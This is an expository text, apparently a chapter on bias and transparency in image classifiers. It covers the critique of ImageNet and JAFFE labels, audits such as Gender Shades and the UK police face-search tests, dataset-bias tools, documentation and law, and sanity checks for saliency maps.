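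Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that the classifier labelled an editor at the Verge, a technology news site, as a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs. One user complained that every picture they uploaded was labelled only for their being black, although the classifier also had labels such as "doctor" and "parent". Crawford and Paglen took the site down at the end of September 2019. Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette* that it now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

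Paglen calls the project a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". It drew attention to labels that had been publicly available for ten years with little comment, and it showed that a classifier trained in the ordinary way on insulting categories will apply them to users. It is a weak test of image classifiers in general. A classifier whose only labels are for people must assign one of them to every face, however poor the match. The project also passed only the face to the classifier, which probably removed much of the clothing and background that might have justified a label such as "flight attendant". The results that people chose to share can't be used to estimate how often any group received an offensive label.

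Most classifiers trained on ImageNet never learned the labels in its person category. Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, point out that the standard 1,000 categories include almost none of them, and Crawford and Paglen themselves say that ImageNet's annual competition left the person category out. This objection wouldn't apply to a model trained on the full dataset. Smits and Wevers also think Crawford and Paglen overstate how deliberately political such lists are and understate how haphazard they are. That does little damage to the broader argument, since people still chose the categories, even if haphazardly.

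### The dispute over JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen introduce their three layers with JAFFE, a much smaller dataset in which ten Japanese women make seven facial expressions. They describe it as intended to help machines recognise emotions in new pictures. On their reading, its taxonomy implies that a photograph can show emotions, and its classes imply that the ones that matter are happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger, plus a neutral state. Labelling a picture "angry" treats a woman imitating anger as a woman with an angry expression. They say all of this assumes a fixed relationship between a person's face and what that person feels.

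Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two psychologists, rejects almost all of this. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but he also has the project's documents. Lyons (2021) explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that the team took the photographs in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how the visual system represents faces. Each volunteer watched her own reflection while posing and triggered the shutter herself. Sixty other Japanese women then rated every picture on a five-point scale for each of the six expressions, so a picture could be rated both strongly surprised and slightly afraid. The researchers compared the model with these ratings, not with the one-word labels. A file supplied with the pictures warns that the expressions are always mixtures and that each label records only the pose the researchers asked for.

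The ratings are evidence against a fixed relationship between faces and feelings. Raters gave "happiness" the highest score for every picture of a volunteer posing happiness, but for pictures of posed fear, "fear" scored highest in only 25% and "surprise" in 31%. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the poses as anger. Lyons accuses Crawford and Paglen of attacking a straw man, and he seems to be right about what JAFFE's makers believed.

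The journal *AI & Society* republished the essay in June 2021. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the journal's editor later removed a figure and the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose, because of concerns about copyright and consent.

But JAFFE did become a training set. Lyons recounts in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) that Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher, heard him give a talk and suggested a collaboration. Together they trained a neural network with the requested poses as the correct answers. Many others have since used JAFFE to compare classifiers, and Lyons doubts that most of them have thought much about the psychology of emotion. Crawford and Paglen were therefore wrong about where the assumption that each face has one correct expression came from, but anyone who trains on the pose labels and ignores the ratings is making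 it. Finding that out requires studying how people reuse a dataset as well as what its makers wrote.

Lyons considers consent the more serious matter. Crawford and Paglen criticise ImageNet's makers for taking people's selfies and holiday photographs without their knowledge. Yet the two exhibited more than a hundred JAFFE pictures at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and more at a fashion event in Paris, although the women pictured had agreed only to their use in non-commercial scientific research. The foundation maintained that the exhibitions counted as such research. Visitors' photographs of the displays spread across social media, and Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a volunteer's face. Crawford had said in an interview that people who found themselves in the exhibition could have their pictures removed. Lyons replies that consent means nothing unless people give it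 beforehand.

Lyons shares the project's wider aims and wants democratic control of surveillance, but he doubts that better categories would make it fair, since surveillance gives the watcher power over the watched whatever the labels are. In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Lyons (2021) describes two tweets in which Paglen responded to his criticism by accusing him of harassment and calling him a phrenologist. Lyons denies the harassment and says that neither Crawford nor Paglen has addressed his objections.

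### Race and gender as numbers

The argument is stronger for datasets designed to classify people. UTKFace, from the University of Tennessee at Knoxville, contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces. As Crawford and Paglen describe it, each photograph is labelled with an estimated age from 0 to 116, a 0 for male or a 1 for female, and a number from 0 to 4 for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". A classifier trained on these labels has to put every face into one of five racial categories, and high accuracy would not show that these categories were the right ones.

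Crawford and Paglen compare this scheme to apartheid South Africa, where the government also tried to sort everyone into a few races. Officials judged people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", and reclassified many of them, sometimes more than once. The comparison shows that a state with strong incentives to make racial categories precise could not keep them stable, though it doesn't show that UTKFace has done similar harm.

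IBM created the Diversity in Faces dataset in response to critics who had shown that its software often failed to recognise people with darker skin. The company collected almost a million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and calculated how evenly they covered a range of skin tones, ages, genders and facial measurements. Three online workers guessed each person's age and gender, with male and female as the only options for gender. Crawford and Paglen object that covering a set of categories evenly does not justify the categories. They also object to the measurements of skull shape, which remind them of the nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to rank races.

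Dropping such categories can also make bias harder to detect. Without some record of skin colour, the critics could not have shown that IBM's software did worse on darker faces. Google announced in 2020 that its vision service would stop labelling people as male or female, because appearance does not reveal gender. Smits and Wevers contrast this with ImageNet's curators, who proposed adding labels for gender, age and skin colour to make the dataset more balanced.

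### Dictionaries, search results and piecework

Smits and Wevers provide better evidence for the general argument than the person labels do. They read the papers that introduced six widely used datasets and found that the makers often gave little justification for their choice of categories.

The team behind Caltech 101, an early dataset, chose its categories by flipping through a dictionary. For MS COCO, a later dataset of everyday scenes, the team combined existing word lists, asked children aged four to eight to name the things they saw around them, and voted on the results. They then dropped every category for which they could not easily find 5,000 pictures, which left about 90. ImageNet's organisers picked the standard 1,000 categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand.

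ImageNet took its full list of categories from WordNet, which was made to organise the English language. A dictionary needs to include insults because people use them, but a list of things to find in photographs has no such need. "Loser" became an ImageNet category because nobody removed it, without anyone having to decide that it was a visible property.

The supply of pictures also affects the categories. A keyword search favours things that people can name unambiguously. Caltech 256 includes Cartman, a character from the cartoon *South Park*, and Smits and Wevers suspect he was included because pictures of him were easy to find in 2007. Search results also determine which pictures represent a word, as with the doctors and nurses in Selvaraju and colleagues' study.

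Several later datasets took their pictures from Flickr, whose users are not representative of people in general and many of whom have since moved to other sites. The makers of PASCAL VOC thought Flickr gave them a "very unbiased dataset" because computer vision researchers had not taken or selected the photographs. Three of the six datasets have a category for iPods. Smits and Wevers call this a temporal bias and say that researchers have paid it almost no attention compared with racial or gender bias.

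Labelling takes by far the most work. About 50,000 people spent two years on ImageNet, and workers spent 70,000 hours on MS COCO. Most of the papers don't disclose what workers were paid. The paper on Visual Genome, another large dataset, reports that workers could earn $6 to $8 an hour if they worked continuously. The US federal minimum wage was then $7.25. Smits and Wevers doubt that many workers could find enough tasks to do so. Dataset makers tested workers before they started and monitored them afterwards, and the MS COCO team discarded all the labels from workers it rated as bad.

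Ruiz writes that the prejudices of these workers inevitably found their way into ImageNet. Those prejudices may have affected which pictures were placed under a label, but the workers did not write the labels. A worker who thought no photograph could show a "debtor" could reject every candidate picture but could not remove the category. LabelMe, an earlier project, let people choose what to label and what to call it. Large datasets replaced this with small, repetitive questions about isolated objects, and Smits and Wevers write that "humans are disciplined into seeing like machines."

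Smits and Wevers make a similar complaint about the often-quoted human error rate of about 5% on ImageNet. It comes from a test of two people, who had to choose among 1,000 labels for 1,500 pictures. This is a classifier's task that few people ever need to do. Smits and Wevers compare it to a contest in reading distant letters between 25 people and 25 pairs of binoculars. A newspaper could report that the binoculars had won, even though people had to look through them to read the letters.

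### Machine seeing and the museum

The binoculars belong to a wider body of work in the humanities that treats computer vision as a way of looking at the world, with a history and a point of view. *Introduction* (Azar, Cox and Impett, 2021) presents a collection of this work titled "Ways of machine seeing", after *Ways of Seeing*, a 1972 television series in which the critic John Berger compared European paintings with advertisements to show how both present women as objects for men to look at. Berger wanted viewers to notice who had arranged the images they saw, and the contributors ask who arranged the images in datasets.

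Researchers disagree about whether the dataset is the right place to start. In Azar and colleagues' account, Nicolas Malevé wants less effort spent on repairing datasets and more attention to the labour and apparatus behind them. Fabian Offert and Peter Bell argue that a vision system can represent pictures in ways that differ from what people reasonably expect, which they call perceptual bias. If they are right, adding more varied pictures will not remove this bias, and researchers will have to study the network as well.

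Examining a dataset also requires access to it. Crawford and Paglen describe a drone system meant to spot violent people in crowds. Its makers trained it on 2,000 images of 25 young volunteers who pretended to punch, stab, shoot, kick and strangle one another. The dataset has no category for harmless actions that look violent, and the makers did not publish how often the system raises false alarms. The public can't download the full dataset, so outsiders can't check what the system counts as violence.

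Commercial vision services pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Recoding Art*, Moreschi and Pereira studied several of them through their mistakes. In 2018 they sent photographs of 654 works on display at the Van Abbemuseum, an art museum in Eindhoven, to five commercial services, from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Facebook, and to YOLO, an open-source program. IDFA's *Recoding Art*, a festival page for the film they made about the project, gives the number of systems as seven, not six, but doesn't list them.

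The systems returned about 55,000 results. One result described a black-and-white Mondrian as "a close up of a window". A Fontana canvas was labeled "refrigerator" and "stove", and IBM's service identified a Max Ernst painting as a jack-o'-lantern. For almost 80% of the works, at least one result named something a department store might sell. Moreschi and Pereira call this group of results an IKEA shopping cart and take it as a sign that a capitalist view of the world is built into the systems.

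There is some support for the idea that the systems are especially inclined to see products. In a longer article in the "Ways of machine seeing" collection, Pereira and Moreschi note that art makes up only a tiny fraction of the pictures on Flickr. They also mention a clothing chain, featured on the home page of Google's service, that used the service to tag patterns and necklines. But 55,000 results for 654 works is about 84 per work, and a test that requires only one product among 84 results is easy to pass. To show a special inclination, one would need to know how often the systems name products in other kinds of pictures.

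Moreschi and Pereira also claim that the errors reveal something about museums. They see the project as institutional critique, a kind of art that exposes how the art world works. Before the project began, Google's service had labelled Duchamp's *Fountain* a plumbing fixture and a urinal, which describes the object accurately but omits what made it a famous artwork. For other works, the services labelled the frame and ignored the painting. They likewise read the product labels as a reminder that artworks are expensive commodities. This is Moreschi and Pereira's interpretation, and they are open about having looked for surprising results instead of correct ones. *Historical continuum and normatization in art collections and datasets* (Moreschi, Jurno and Beiguelman, 2022) reports later experiments with a Brazilian museum in which the tags "white man" and "politician" overlapped. That association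 could come from the collection as easily as from the software.

Finally, they showed some of the works to people on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where ImageNet's labels came from. Five workers described a painting of a reclining nude by Jan Sluijters. One called it "very sexual", another wrote that "the woman is ugly", and a third saw "a woman at rest". All five said it was art, and they took only about two minutes. Pereira and Moreschi found the workers' quick, literal descriptions hard to distinguish from the services' output, and attributed this to the haste that such badly paid work requires.

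## Testing from outside and disclosing how a system was made: the case for audits

Moreschi and Pereira tested commercial vision services without seeing inside them and collected surprising mistakes. Unlike an audit, their work did not measure how often mistakes happened. Advocates of audits argue that people affected by a classifier mostly need to know how often it is wrong about people like them, and what its makers built it from. If a face search wrongly links a woman to a crime, evidence that the system makes this mistake in one out of ten searches for women like her would help her lawyer far more than a heatmap of her face.

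An audit needs only the system's outputs, so a company can't prevent one by keeping its weights secret. A theorem covered later also lends some support to querying a model directly. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of image classifiers, defines transparency as disclosing which groups of people appear in the training and test images. The definition doesn't mention a model's internals. The paper defines accountability as reporting performance for each group and working to close the gaps.

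### How an audit works

A typical audit has four steps:

1. Choose the groups or conditions to compare, such as skin types, hospitals or kinds of lighting.
2. Collect test pictures with known correct answers, including enough from every group.
3. Run the classifier and calculate a separate error rate for each group.
4. Where possible, change one attribute at a time and see whether the answer changes.

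The second and third steps matter because an average mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose a test set has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the classifier misclassifies 9 people from group A and 30 from group B. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, even though it misclassifies 30% of group B. If the test set had 500 people from each group, the same classifier with the same error rates would make 155 mistakes, and its accuracy would be 84.5%.

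Even balanced groups give imprecise error rates if they are tiny. An observed error rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 21% to 40% if 100 people were tested, but about 7% to 65% if only ten were.

The fourth step helps separate causes that occur together. If most photographs of group B are also badly lit, the auditor can darken the photographs of group A and run them through the classifier again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they pasted the copyright tag onto an image of a sports car. Changing one feature at a time is easy with a tag but hard with a face, because editing someone's apparent age or skin colour usually changes other things too.

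Auditors need two error rates to measure the accuracy of face recognition software. The software compares two photographs and returns a similarity score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as a match. NIST, the US standards institute, measures false negatives by counting how many pairs of photographs of the same person score below the threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so an error rate means little unless the auditor also reports the threshold.

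### Gender Shades

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies described its training data or reported results on existing tests.

The existing test sets were part of the problem. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a standard test for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin.

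Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which had many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers grouped the first three types as "lighter" and the last three as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances.

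| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing only men with women, or only lighter faces with darker ones, would have missed much of this. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces overall, but almost no darker men and about a third of darker women.

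Even if the African parliaments published worse photographs, that can't account for the whole gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, since its portraits were sharp and consistent and its parliament had both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or on lighter women, but got 23.8% of darker women wrong.

The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017, before publishing them in February 2018. All three released new versions within about seven months of the audit. In a second test on the same portraits in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and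 made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

This is good evidence that the companies could fix the fault fairly quickly, and it suggests that naming them helped. It is weaker evidence that the services improved in general, since a company can tune its software to a known kind of test. The results also depended heavily on the confidence threshold. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the independent one, because IBM counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence.

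Making a gender classifier more accurate doesn't necessarily improve face recognition. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, and found 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. After the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

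### The British police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, they run about 25,000 searches a month with software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found that when the right person was in the database, the software returned them in over 99% of searches.

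False positive rates varied much more between groups. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that at one lower threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, a gap that, as in Gender Shades, doesn't show up in the figure for the whole racial group.

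The Home Office describes this as a higher risk for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It adds that trained staff check every suggested match and that no match counts as evidence on its own. These checks probably prevent many mistakes, but the laboratory's error rates don't measure how many.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced any potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The drop in potential matches doesn't show how many correct matches the police lost, because the 56% included wrong suggestions. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters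 which threshold was in use, so outsiders could not know which of the published error rates applied.

The public learned of all this late. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) says her department received the first findings in March 2024. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called this disappointing. An audit does little for the people it concerns while its findings stay inside a government department, as these did for twenty months.

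Better software was available. Cognitec told the trade press that the police were running an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* cites NIST's records as evidence that later versions had improved for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on that system reports that at some settings it was accurate, with no significant variation between demographic groups. The bias in face searches is therefore avoidable, although the test result holds only at those settings.

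Demographic disparities persist in NIST's September 2026 results for software that compares two faces, even as the leading companies change (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). For software that estimates age from a face, the ranking depends on the ages, demographic groups, image resolution and age threshold that matter to the user (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

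Auditors also have to decide how to express a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose one system has false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% for two groups, and another has 2% and 4%. The first has the larger ratio, 10 compared with 2, but the smaller difference, 0.9 percentage points compared with 2. An auditor who compared only ratios would choose the second system, even though its false positive rate is higher for both groups. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Publishing each group's error rates avoids much of the difficulty, because readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

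### Judging a system by its results

In medicine, auditors can measure what happens to patients, not just error rates on stored pictures. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas.

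Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, so screening with AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The improvement held across ages and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

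The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers that were then found between screenings, known as interval cancers. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if the upper end of this interval showed a rate at most 20% higher, and 1.18 is just within that limit. Since the interval also includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

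None of these results depends on knowing how the system recognises a tumour. A health service deciding whether to adopt it would learn more from this trial than from attribution maps, because a map can't show that screening finds more cancers. Random assignment also made the two groups of women comparable, which an audit of a system already in use can rarely do. But the trial tested one combination of software, radiologists and X-ray equipment in Sweden. If a hospital elsewhere uses a different machine, or the manufacturer updates the software, someone has to check the system again.

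### Conditions, causes and groups that audits miss

An audit tests only the conditions its designers include. The parliamentary portraits in Gender Shades showed cooperative people facing the camera in good light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. Similarly, object classifiers often do worse on household goods from poorer countries, and an audit that used only pictures from rich countries could miss this.

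It is also hard to infer causes from error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell whether the services misclassified darker-skinned women because of skin colour itself, or because these women had face shapes, hairstyles or other ways of presenting their gender that were rare in the training data. Each cause would need a different fix. After the audit, the companies' statements emphasised more varied data, but the companies did not publish enough detail to show what had reduced the errors.

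An audit also can't reveal a gap between groups that nobody defined. Gender Shades used two genders and two ranges of skin type, so it could not show whether classifiers did worse on older darker-skinned women than on younger ones. Adding three age bands would split its 1,270 people into twelve groups averaging 106 people, and every further division makes the estimates less certain. Sometimes the records lack the information needed to divide people into groups. Carey writes in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray collections reported race or ethnicity.

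### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool that looks for possible causes of error before anyone trains a classifier. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic specialised in patients at high risk of cancer, used its own type of camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A classifier trained on these photographs could learn that rulers and good cameras indicate cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a related case in which a classifier gave 40% more false positives when doctors had drawn on the skin.

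The method behind the news reports is G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed from the group's earlier work, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*. It gives each recorded attribute of the pictures two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, measured as entropy, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose half the pictures show cancer, and rulers appear in 80% of the cancer pictures and 20% of the others. Before looking for a ruler, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.72 bits, so the ruler has a utility of 0.28. (The researchers also adjust the scores for chance.)

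An attribute with high utility can't serve as a shortcut if the classifier can't detect it. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the picture alone. The researchers divide the pictures into several parts, train the network on all but one and test it on the part left out, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. A network might guess that a picture contains a ruler just by recognising cancer, so they train separate networks on the cancer pictures and the benign ones.

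They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from, although it has nothing to do with cancer. The original height remained detectable after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions, so the pixels must still contain traces of the source.

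To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the pictures and varied how well it predicted cancer during training. They then reversed the relationship for testing, so the mark pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had been as useful for predicting cancer as the riskiest real attributes, the classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random cancer picture a higher score than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. This is a worst case, since it is harder to detect which camera took a picture than to detect an obvious mark, and the camera's relationship with cancer is unlikely to reverse completely.

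The scores identify attributes that may be a problem, but a genuine symptom would also score highly on both measures, and Drenkow and colleagues say that experts must decide which attributes are legitimate. The tool can't test an attribute that nobody recorded, so it would catch the rulers only if someone had noted which pictures contained one. The score of 0.000 for skin colour means that skin colour doesn't help to predict the label in this collection. This could happen if nearly all the patients had light skin, so the score doesn't show that a classifier trained on these pictures will work equally well for everyone.

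### Datasheets, model cards and the law

In 2018, Gebru and several colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The idea comes from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its operating conditions and test results. A datasheet for ImageNet could have warned users that its categories came from a dictionary and that some of them described people in insulting terms.

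Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, do the same for a finished model. A card states the intended uses, the training and test data, and the error rates for different groups and combinations of groups. In one example, breaking down a smile detector's results by group showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did people in other groups. A good model card is in effect a published audit, but the developers do the auditing and decide which groups to include.

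Developers tend to leave out the information that outsiders need most. In 2024, Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often left the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact empty. Most of these cards were voluntary, and developers have little reason to advertise a model's weaknesses.

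The European Union's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that identifies people from a distance by their faces, software that recognises emotions, and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Suppliers must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and examine the data for biases. Their technical documentation must cover where the data came from, how people labelled them, and how accurate the system is for the specific groups it will be used on. Suppliers must also give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks.

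Most of the documentation goes to regulators and customers, so the person in front of the camera may never see it. For many high-risk uses, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But a suspect who doesn't know that the police used a classifier has no reason to ask, and the right to an explanation doesn't include the full test results.

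The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as face recognition, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards suppliers need were not ready. The text in force sets the binding dates. The Act doesn't cover the British police, whose delay in publishing the Cognitec results shows why a duty to disclose can matter.

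## Do attribution maps show what a model has learned? The experiments

Many people use attribution maps to look for the cue behind a classifier's failures, because error rates from an audit don't identify it. A map can reveal such a cue only if the map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers can test this by changing the network and computing the map again.

### Scrambling the network

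In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some methods produced maps that looked strikingly like that output. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, so its output can't explain how a classifier works. But it often marks the object that the label names, so people could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

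The researchers proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the trained network's. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels and does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

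The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

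For Integrated Gradients, visual inspection and rank correlation gave different results. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But when they kept the plus or minus sign of each attribution, the ranking of the pixels stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients gives little or no importance to pixels whose values are close to the baseline. With a black baseline and a white digit on a black background, only the digit can receive any importance, whatever the network's weights are. The shape in the map therefore comes from the picture, and the network determines only the signs and sizes of the attributions, which are much harder to judge by eye.

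### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures could have caused the failures. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to it, and a random network has little else to respond to, so even an excellent method could give the same map for both. Photographs from ImageNet, which often show one object in the centre, may have the same problem.

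They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one task, each picture contained two small photographs, one from a group that included acorns, espressos and gondolas, and one from a group that included woks, payphones and baboons. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. For a picture with an espresso and a baboon, the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted both objects when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training.

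This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps do depend on the model in some cases. It is less informative about ordinary photographs, where the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they argue that when the tasks are chosen carefully, the test is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

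Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁) × (2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two maps in one patch, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Suppose both variances are 1 and c₂ is 0.01. The second fraction is then 1 for identical maps and about 0.005 for unrelated maps, whose covariance is 0. A method that produced fresh random noise for every model would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

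Another problem with randomising from the top down is that even a faithful map may stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever random numbers replace the weights above. The map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after. Many networks also copy activations past each layer, so randomising a single layer may change little. When Binder and colleagues did this to a 34-layer network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels still correlated with the original scores.

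The randomisation test also ranks methods differently from other measures of faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the input gradient and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but much better when the researchers blurred regions of the image and compared the effect on the output with the maps. Binder helped to invent LRP, so he had some stake in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the argument about noise, which is a theorem.

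Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods then did worse, and on one network the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34. The other version does without SSIM. It sorts the attributions into bins, measures how evenly they are spread using entropy, and calculates how much the entropy rises when every weight becomes random:

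score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A map of a random network should be close to disordered, so a higher score is better. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random attributions, even when every weight was random.

Despite these objections, the original idea still holds as a minimum requirement, and it exposed methods whose maps look good on photographs for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels, and a researcher can detect this only by knowing which pixels are right.

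### Classifiers with a known rule

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SMERF, a benchmark in which the researchers control the rule that a network learns. The pictures are black squares, 64 pixels wide, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers label each of the twelve possible combinations according to a rule, train a network to near-perfect accuracy on all of them, and check that it follows the rule by comparing pictures that differ in only one object.

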